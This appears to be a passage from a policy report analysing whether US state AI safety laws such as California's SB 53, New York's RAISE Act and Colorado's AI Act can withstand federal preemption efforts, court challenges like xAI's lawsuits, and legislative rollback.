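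EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law and that preemption must come from Congress. EPIC argued that people expect companies to obey the law, so complying with it deceives no one. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, told the FTC that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law preempts state law. The International Center for Law & Economics also wrote that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act".

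EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot cancel a state law. But Congress passed the FTC Act, and a company could ask a court to find that the act itself preempts Colorado's law, whatever powers the commission has. The better answer to the FTC is that disclosure removes the conflict.

The FTC's deception theory barely applies to the frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not tell a developer what answers its model must give. A developer may promise in its framework to block requests for help with biological weapons, but it publishes that promise, and the FTC's complaint is about aims that companies conceal. A later administration could even use the commission's broad view of deception against a developer that misled the public about its safeguards.

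### Pressure on state legislators

The White House helped block Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill in Utah in early 2026 without using any of these tools. The bill dealt partly with child safety, a subject Trump had told his advisers to exclude from their proposal to Congress.

Utah could have challenged a funding condition or an FCC rule in court, but it has nothing to challenge if its own legislators drop a bill after hearing from the White House. Such pressure also takes little time or effort, which may be why the administration used it while its agencies were missing their deadlines. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states about bills it disliked, and described this as a "whack-a-mole" approach in place of a real federal policy.

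The effect of these contacts is hard to judge. Utah's bill might have failed anyway, and a legislator who never introduces a bill leaves no record of why. The rise in state AI bills in 2026 suggests that the order did not deter most states. Federal pressure could explain the slight fall in enacted laws, but governors' worries about burdening the industry could explain it equally well.

The administration had much less influence in Illinois, where the frontier bill passed almost unanimously. The White House probably has the most influence over Republican legislators who need the president's support. None of the three states with frontier laws has a Republican governor or legislature, so this pressure is more likely to keep other states from passing such laws than to get existing ones repealed.

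That could still weaken the hedge in the long run, because Republicans in Congress would have fewer home-state laws to protect from preemption.

### Voiding a law and discouraging one

A court ruling that voided SB 53 would end developers' duties to publish a framework and report incidents to California, but criticism from federal officials would not. A developer that stopped publishing its framework because the Commerce Department had listed SB 53 as onerous would still risk a penalty of $1 million per violation, and could not use the listing as a defense.

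The threat of losing federal money mainly deters legislatures that have not yet acted. Suppose a legislature thinks a new AI law would create a 10 percent chance of losing $400 million in broadband money. The expected loss is $40 million, which could be enough to defeat the bill even if the state would probably win in court. The threat can work as long as the money is in doubt, even if Commerce never publishes a list.

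The threat of FTC enforcement can also discourage companies from complying with state laws, and EPIC argued that the FTC was using it this way. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act under Section 5, but an investigation is expensive, and a developer might rather risk a dispute with a state than with a federal agency. The FTC is less likely to discourage compliance with the frontier laws, because it would have little to object to in a company publishing a framework.

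Threats also lose force when nobody carries them out. By the time the Illinois legislature passed its bill, Commerce and the FTC had both missed their March deadlines, and no state had visibly lost money.

If a later president revoked Trump's order, every state law that had survived until then would still be in force. A final court judgment against a state law would remain in effect after the revocation, because only a higher court or a change in the law could undo its effect. Revoking the order also would not revive the bills that states had dropped because of it. Legislators would have to reintroduce and pass them, and developers would have no duties under them until then.

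## Whether state AI laws survive in court

Companies can challenge a state AI law no matter who is president, and if they win, even an administration that supports the law cannot bring it back. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. But Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has challenged other AI laws in California, Minnesota and Colorado. Its California case could affect how much any state can require a developer to disclose.

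Opponents challenge state AI laws mainly under the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to make companies speak, and the Commerce Clause, which limits a state's power over business outside its borders.

### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. Governments still make companies disclose a great deal, from the fat content of food to the side effects of drugs. Courts apply one of three tests, depending mainly on the kind of statement the law requires:

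| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes little further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Opinions and most other compelled speech | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly |

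The mildest test is named after *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require such advertisements to mention that those clients might still owe court costs. Several appeals courts have since used the test outside advertising, including the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California.

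Opinions get more protection than commercial facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial kinds of content. According to a court brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI transparency laws, the court reasoned that a platform's existing policies might be commercial facts, but a statement of whether and how it moderates topics the state has singled out would reveal its opinions on divisive questions.

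### The challenge to California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was unconstitutionally vague.

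On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. He treated the training data summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In its appeal, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force.

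xAI wants strict scrutiny and would confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising or, failing that, to offers of a sale. California wants the *Zauderer* test and compares its law to other factual product disclosures. xAI's claim that the law discriminates by content, because it exempts systems for security, aircraft and defense, seems weak to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, since those exemptions have nothing to do with a developer's views.

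California has difficulty finding a limit to its argument. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. If a state can require companies to disclose anything customers might like to know, it can make them disclose almost anything about their business.

xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail the law demands. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted fairly general summaries. If California accepts these, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable.

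### What the argument would do to SB 53

A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do little harm to the frontier laws. A broad First Amendment ruling could extend to the disclosure duties in all three, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the newsletter that the courts would probably side with California. But even if they upheld AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny, companies would have a firmer basis for challenging other disclosure laws than under *Zauderer*.

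Parts of SB 53, such as the release report listing a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, look like ordinary product disclosure. The frontier AI framework is harder to defend because it requires judgments about catastrophic risk, and people disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

Suppose a developer thinks the danger is science fiction. To comply with SB 53, it must still publish a document organized around the legislature's definition of catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly analysis says developers must explain "whether and how" they manage that risk, which is uncomfortably close to what the Ninth Circuit objected to in *X Corp.*

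California has a reasonable answer. The state chooses the topics, but the developer decides what to say about them, and could write that it considers the risk negligible and explain what it does instead. Most of the framework describes procedures the company follows, such as how it protects model weights, and *X Corp.* suggests that a company's existing policies can be commercial speech. Preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon is also less politically divisive than deciding what counts as hate speech. The state's case is probably weakest on the explanation of risk thresholds, where a description of policy is hard to separate from an opinion about the future.

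A court order on climate disclosure hints at how judges might divide these duties, though the order was only temporary. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit halted a California law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate risks, pending an appeal, but let a law on disclosing greenhouse gas emissions go ahead, according to Mondaq. A safety framework resembles the risk report, whereas an incident report is closer to an emissions figure.

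The confidential reporting duties in SB 53 are easier to defend in court. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about price increases to a state agency. The court found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. *What you don't know can hurt you*, an article in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes that in the Ninth Circuit a duty to report to the government now faces strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement. A duty to report a theft of model weights that led to someone being hurt does not compel such a statement.

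xAI itself distinguishes reports to a government from disclosures to the public. If courts accepted that distinction and struck down the published frameworks, California's emergency office could go on receiving incident reports and internal-use summaries. People in other states would lose the part of SB 53 that now reaches them directly. The hedge would shrink from a national one to something closer to a Californian one.

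SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also be easier to defend in court, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But if developers no longer had to publish a framework, the ban would have fewer statements to cover.

### The Minnesota case

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, arguing that the state's law against AI "nudification" bans too much protected speech. The law took effect on August 1. It bars companies from letting people use their software to make realistic images of an identifiable person that show intimate body parts not visible in the original photo. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation. xAI says a company can be liable even if it neither knew about nor intended the image.

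On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement backing parts of xAI's case against Minnesota's nudify ban, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department argued that Minnesota went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request for an injunction against Minnesota's anti-nudification app law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* says the main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. Frank also found no irreparable harm to xAI and a strong public interest in enforcing the law. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex" and says he left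 them for later.

The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled again.

Judges usually halt a law during an appeal only if they see some merit in the challenge, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota. But it is weak evidence of how the frontier laws would fare, because Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, and the appeals court did not explain why it disagreed with him. Minnesota's law also has a problem of its own. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), by a critic of both Musk and nudification apps, argued that the law was not narrowly tailored to its target.

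The frontier laws differ from both of the laws that xAI is fighting:

| | SB 53 | AB 2013 | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits what a model may produce | No | No | Yes |
| Makes a developer publish information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requires judgments about future risk | Yes | No | No |
| Lets a developer redact trade secrets | Yes | Not expressly | Not relevant |
| Reaches models released before it passed | No, for release reports | Yes, back to 2022 | Applies to any covered tool now in use |

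SB 53 is therefore easier to defend than AB 2013 against claims that it exposes trade secrets, but harder to defend against claims that it compels developers to state opinions. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction rule a "safety valve". A frontier law that banned the release of dangerous models, as New York's first bill would have done, would be closer to Minnesota's law, because a developer could argue that the state was suppressing speech rather than requiring it.

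The Minnesota case also shows how much a temporary order can weaken a state law as a hedge. If a court blocked a state safety law for two years of a four-year presidential term and then upheld it, the law would have protected nobody for half the term. Developers are less likely to get such an order against SB 53, since a company that has complied for a year will struggle to claim an emergency. A challenge to the New York or Illinois law could also face Frank's objection about delay, because both passed months ago. Developers could still win any of these cases in the final ruling.

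### What the pork case decided

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. The frontier laws put the same duties on local and out-of-state developers, so a challenger would have to rely on the laws' effects outside the state, as Perault and Ramaswamy did in criticizing the RAISE Act.

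The Supreme Court made that harder on May 11, 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, and from their offspring. Californians ate about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it came from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns. The producers said this would raise their costs by 9.2 percent.

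In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), industry groups argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws, such as taxes and environmental rules, influence what people do elsewhere. After *Ross*, a developer cannot defeat California's SB 53 just by showing that it has become a national standard.

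The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). They lost this argument too, but only by five votes to four, and the majority could not agree on why. Six justices were willing to keep weighing burdens against benefits in future cases. Five, including Amy Coney Barrett, thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. Barrett still voted against them because she thought judges had no way to compare money with Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

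A court would probably not get as far as comparing a state AI law's compliance costs with the harms it addresses, because a frontier developer would first have to show a substantial burden. Even industry's high estimate of the cost of similar federal reports is a tiny share of a large developer's revenue. If a court did make the comparison, the developer might hope to win Justice Barrett's vote, since deaths and property damage are easier to compare with compliance costs than cruelty to pigs is.

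### What the pork case left open

California's pork law applied to meat sold in California. Gorsuch contrasted it with an Illinois corporate takeover law that the Court had struck down in 1982, which could have governed deals involving no Illinois shareholder. The Court did not settle in *Ross* exactly how far a state can regulate conduct with no connection to that state.

SB 53's weakest point under the Commerce Clause is that its wording also covers developers with no connection to California. Such a company would have a good argument that the state could not regulate it. A court would probably bar California from applying the law to that company but leave it in force for developers in San Francisco. New York's act avoids most of the problem because it applies only to models with some link to the state.

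Conflicting state rules could create a stronger case against the laws. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois requirement for curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. Two states that demanded incompatible training methods would put a developer in a similar position, but the frontier laws do not make such demands. Developers may be able to limit the effects of even a ban on certain outputs to one state. xAI told the Minnesota court that it would suspend features for users there.

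Congress can consent to state laws that would otherwise burden interstate trade too much. A federal statute that expressly preserved the three frontier laws would therefore remove most of the Commerce Clause risk, but it could not cure a First Amendment violation.

### The ruling that would settle most

The challenge to Oregon's drug-price law could have the widest effect on AI disclosure, though the law doesn't concern AI. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review the *Stolfi* decision, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists two questions in the petition. One is whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for a government reporting requirement, and whether a state passes it just by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. The other concerns trade secrets in highly regulated industries.

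On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court, whether they should take the case. Morgan (2026) reports in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that they make such requests for only about a dozen petitions a term. xAI had already filed its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). According to Morgan, xAI warned that if Oregon's law stands, a government could demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting.

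The request gives the Trump administration a say in a case that could weaken state AI laws. But the solicitor general also has an interest in protecting federal disclosure rules for food, medicines and company finances, which a broad win for the drug industry could endanger too.

If the Supreme Court declines the case, the Ninth Circuit's AB 2013 decision will matter most for SB 53. The decision would bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. The Ninth Circuit could also rule narrowly, for example by holding only that xAI had not justified a temporary order.

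A broad Supreme Court ruling against compelled disclosure would apply to Congress as well as the states. Because the FRONTIER Act would also make developers publish safety frameworks, the ruling could remove the state safeguard and block its most likely federal replacement. Morgan, who opposes Oregon's law, describes disclosure as a middle course for legislators who will neither ban a practice nor leave it alone. Without that option, some legislators would give up on AI safety rules, and others might turn to mandatory testing or limits on release, which would cost developers far more than publishing a document.

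## Whether states keep their own AI laws

State legislators can remove an AI law more easily than Congress or the courts can, because they wrote it. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature replaced the country's first comprehensive AI law with a much narrower one, seven weeks before the original would have taken effect. Most of the opposition to the original law was local, and the governor voiced some of it on the day he signed that law. Colorado can still look as if it gave in to Washington, because the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against the law less than three weeks before the legislature replaced it.

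### Colorado's first law

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at college. Developers of these systems and the businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differences in how a system treated or affected people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait.

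Legislators modeled the act on a Connecticut bill that died after the state's Democratic governor threatened a veto. According to MultiState, Colorado passed its version a day later, on the last day of its session. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports votes of 41–22 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate, with about six House Democrats opposed.

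Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the act in May 2024 but wrote to legislators that it might harm the industry and that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. He had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because its February 2026 effective date left time to change it (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Four weeks after signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it.

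Legislators tried and failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis and Weiser then joined a U.S. senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver in asking for a delay until January 2027. Polis also supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, while Weiser opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The moratorium would have blocked the law that Polis had signed a year earlier.

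In August 2025, Colorado Governor Jared Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, and added the state's AI law to the agenda. Consumer groups, unions and some technology companies reached a tentative deal on a Sunday night. It had collapsed by Monday, mainly over how liable developers should be when their systems discriminated, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The legislature instead delayed the law's start date to June 30, 2026. Brianna Titone, one of the lead sponsors, took her name off the bill in protest.

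Colorado Governor Polis assembled a working group in October 2025 that met privately (Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026)). On March 17, 2026, he endorsed the group's unanimous plan to drop the act's audit requirements and focus on telling people when AI was involved in a decision (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026)). xAI sued on April 9.

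### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department's theory

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) focused mainly on an exception in the act, which left the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" out of its definition of algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the state had therefore banned one kind of unequal treatment while approving another, and would force the company to change the answers of its model, Grok, to fit the state's views. The company said this violated the First Amendment and, because the exception favored some groups, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

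xAI also said that the act's key terms were too vague and that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The company has no office in Colorado, yet the act applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. The complaint quoted Polis's reservations, as well as Weiser's comment in August 2025 that the act was "really problematic". Weiser now had to defend in court a law that he had criticized in public.

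On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department relied only on equal protection. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), it argued that the act's diversity exception authorized discrimination and that the act compelled discrimination by exposing companies to liability for unequal results they never intended.

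Suppose an employer has 10 jobs, and its AI system recommends eight men and two women from equal numbers of male and female applicants. The developer fears a claim, so it adjusts the system until it recommends five of each. Three men lose offers because of their sex, and the department would blame the state. Colorado could have replied that the act required reasonable care rather than equal results, and that it covered only differences that were already "unlawful". No judge has ruled on the question.

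The department's theory poses little danger to the frontier laws, which do not ask developers to compare how models treat different groups. How the department entered the case matters more. The judge had to let it join because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the U.S. attorney general certifies as important. A typical challenge to SB 53 would include no equal protection claim, so the department would need another way to oppose the law. It could bring its own suit against California, or file a statement supporting the company, as Constantin reported it did in Minnesota.

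### The pause in enforcement

Weiser agreed to a pause on the day the department joined, and a magistrate judge approved it on April 27. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, stops the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI can make that request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules.

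The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26, about two months before the replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the state adopted final rules on December 15, xAI could wait until January 12 to file. If the judge then took four months to decide, the attorney general could not act on any violation before May 27, leaving the law unenforced for almost five months after it took effect.

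Colorado's law was on hold before it took effect because the official responsible for defending it preferred to wait. Minnesota's attorney general, by contrast, fought xAI's requests to block the state's nudification ban, as AI Challenge Watch records, and kept the ban in force for two months.

### What the replacement removed

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The House had passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, far wider margins than the original act received. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) compares the two laws in detail:

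| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management program and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice to people when AI helps decide about them | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavorable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | Yes, through an appeal | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
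| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | No general right | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

People in Colorado keep the right to learn that an automated system contributed to their rejection, and they can have mistakes in their personal data corrected. But no company has to check in advance whether its system discriminates. Discrimination is usually visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, so a rejected applicant who sees only their own is unlikely to detect it.

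Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, told reporters that the bill did "nowhere near enough" but voted for it because some regulation was better than none, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). A coalition of unions and consumer groups called it a good first step.

### How much was federal pressure?

The order of events points mainly to causes inside Colorado. Polis raised his objections while Joe Biden was president. The legislature delayed the act and Polis formed his working group before Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The working group then finished its plan before xAI sued.

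The bill's text is even better evidence. It was virtually identical to the March draft with one exception, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The draft gave companies up to 90 days to fix a violation, and this provision had no expiration date. Legislators made the bill stricter by cutting the period to 60 days and having the provision expire in 2030. If the Justice Department's intervention had frightened them into weakening the law, the bill should have become milder after April 24.

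Federal policy still had some effect. Trump's order singled out Colorado three months before the working group reported, and Rodriguez told a committee that he was responding to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI." The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) says the order and the lawsuit added pressure for a narrower law. The pause also weakened the bargaining position of anyone who wanted to refuse a compromise. Before April, they could expect the old act to begin in June, but after the pause it would have begun with nobody enforcing it.

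Rodriguez mostly blamed lobbying money, which he joked could have built a new wing of the Capitol. Colorado would probably have weakened its law under any president, though perhaps later and not as much.

Federal attacks on Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination continued after the state gave way and repealed it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the ban.

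### California's veto and Virginia's

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener sponsored both. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors, be able to shut a model down, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company is now suing states over AI laws, supported it.

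In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53 still depends on computing power and the developer's revenue, so it did not really address that objection. Wiener instead dropped the power to stop a release, the shutdown requirement and the audits. The law Newsom signed requires developers to describe their safeguards but, unlike the vetoed bill, does not provide for evaluating them.

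Federal policy also changed between the two decisions. Biden's reporting requirement was in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but had ended by the time he signed SB 53. A hedge needs states to act after the federal government withdraws, as California did. But Newsom might have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 in 2024 too, so the change in his decision does not show how much federal policy mattered.

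In March 2025, under the same federal administration, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, by contrast, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's act. He argued that it would discourage jobs and investment and that existing laws already protected people from discrimination. Polis and Connecticut's governor, both Democrats, had raised much the same economic worries. A governor of either party gets blamed if a large employer leaves, while the benefits of an AI safety law are hard to see even when it works.

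### How New York's RAISE Act changed after it passed

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only days after Trump's order, but on condition that legislators amend it. New York governors often do this. They can threaten to veto a bill and then negotiate "chapter amendments", which the legislature passes in its next session. The final text of March 2026 was therefore quite different from the bill that legislators had first approved. The rewriting removed or reduced:

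- a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- a duty to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt
- coverage of smaller models distilled from larger ones
- penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which fell to $1 million and $3 million

Supporters of the changes can describe them as alignment with California. A developer can now use the same framework and definitions in New York and California, which weakens the criticism that state laws form a patchwork. The changes also added provisions that the first New York bill lacked, including the DIGIT office and the registration of large developers.

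The aim of matching California's law explains only part of what New York gave up. New York's final act still has a shorter reporting deadline than California's and a higher penalty for repeat violations, so the negotiators were willing to differ from California when they cared enough. They could also have kept the duty to report stolen model weights.

The decision to drop the release ban is harder to judge, because the ban was more open to a free speech challenge and removing it may have made the rest of the act safer in court. The other three changes mostly weakened the law, and alignment was a convenient reason to accept them.

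### Money, and threats to leave

Industry groups can pressure state officials more cheaply than they can Congress. In 2025 Meta put $20 million into a political committee for state races in California. The state had 100 legislative seats up for election in 2026, so the committee would have $200,000 per race if it spread the money evenly, and much more if it picked a few. A legislator who expects such a campaign may soften a bill before any money is spent.

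Leading the Future, the pro-industry network, chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target, and he lost his congressional primary. But Wiener won his race despite sponsoring the more controversial SB 1047, so sponsoring AI safety legislation does not seem to end a political career. One primary is also not enough to separate the effect of the advertising from everything else voters considered.

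Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules, and by Gage's count, safety groups and populist critics together outspent the groups favoring light regulation in the 2026 midterms. This spending now makes it less politically risky for a legislator to defend a frontier AI law. It helps less in closed working groups or in talks over amendments, where companies' lobbyists negotiate the wording.

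Companies can also threaten to leave. The Gazette reported that a multi-billion-dollar technology company that had decided to move out of Colorado cited the state's AI rules as a concern. The company may have had other motives, and it had little to lose by citing the rules. Governor Polis was already looking for arguments to narrow the law. The same threat would be less convincing against California's SB 53, because a developer cannot escape that law just by moving its headquarters.

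### New officials in January 2027

Newsom leaves office in January 2027 because California limits governors to two terms. His successor cannot repeal SB 53 without the legislature or dismiss the attorney general, who is elected separately. But the new governor will oversee the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports, and will propose the budget for reading them. The governor will also decide what to do with the advice Newsom requested on requiring outside verification. A governor who wanted to please the industry could leave SB 53 untouched and veto every bill to strengthen it.

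New York's governor has more influence over the state's own law, because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor nominates. Hochul insisted on the weaker final text, but she then built the office to enforce it and suggested in September 2026 that the state look into a "kill switch". If DIGIT used its rules to require reports of stolen weights, it would restore part of what she had negotiated away, without another vote in the legislature.

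Colorado will have the largest turnover. Polis and Weiser both reach their term limits in January 2027, and so does Rodriguez, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. All three promised in 2024 to revise the first law, and they will leave office within days of the second one taking effect. Their successors will inherit xAI's lawsuit and can choose to fight it harder.

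### Whether state and federal reversals share causes

A state law is a poor hedge if the states retreat for the same reasons as Washington. The main decisions since 2024 do not show them moving together:

| Date | State decision | Was Biden's AI order in force? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Connecticut's bill dies after a veto threat | Yes |
| May 2024 | Colorado's governor signs the AI Act with reservations | Yes |
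| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Yes |
| March 2025 | Virginia's governor vetoes a bill like Colorado's | No |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | No |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, subject to rewriting | No |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act | No |
| 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | No |

All three frontier laws came after Trump revoked Biden's order, and the one earlier frontier bill in the table was vetoed. Partisanship probably explains some of this. Laws on discrimination did worse because they applied to far more businesses, which led to more opposition within their states, and because they conflicted with the Trump administration's views on diversity programs.

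The overlapping causes are economic. Trump, Polis, Newsom and Youngkin all worried about driving away a valuable industry, and many of the same companies lobby in Washington, Sacramento and Albany. A recession, or a well-funded national campaign against AI rules, could push Congress and several states in the same direction at once.

A shared cause of repeal can make losing every state's law much more likely, even when each state looks fairly reliable. Suppose, hypothetically, that California, New York and Illinois each have a 20 percent chance of repealing their frontier laws. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that all three repeal is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose half of each state's risk comes from a single event, such as an industry campaign, that has a 10 percent chance of happening and would lead all three to repeal. Each state's risk is still 20 percent,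 but the chance of losing all three laws rises to about 10 percent.

The states' record suggests that their decisions are partly independent of federal ones. Partisan conflict keeps them fairly independent of a Republican president's decisions, but industry pressure makes the states and Washington more likely to move together under either party. Under a Democratic president, partisan conflict would no longer protect that independence in these three states.

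When legislators have weakened or postponed AI laws, they have mostly done so before the laws took effect. Colorado's two-year delay gave opponents two regular sessions and a special session in which to try again. SB 53 is already in effect, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois framework and audit duties begin a year later, so opponents have the whole 2027 session to weaken or postpone the only compulsory audit in the three laws.

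## Attorneys general and existing consumer protection law

If a state repealed all its AI laws, its attorney general could still sue an AI company for misleading customers. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. These bans apply to chatbot companies as they do to car dealers. In 2026, at least 11 states used such laws against OpenAI, and of those states only California also has a frontier AI law.

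### How a deception case works

Most state consumer protection statutes resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, though the details vary. To prove deception, a state usually has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It normally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim.

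Unfairness is a separate theory of liability and does not require a false statement. Under the usual test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Selling a dangerous product could therefore be unfair even if the company said nothing about safety.

An attorney general can investigate a company before suing it by issuing a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The company must hand over documents or answer questions under oath, although it can ask a court to narrow the demand. In an AI case, the state could demand internal test results that the developer never meant to publish.

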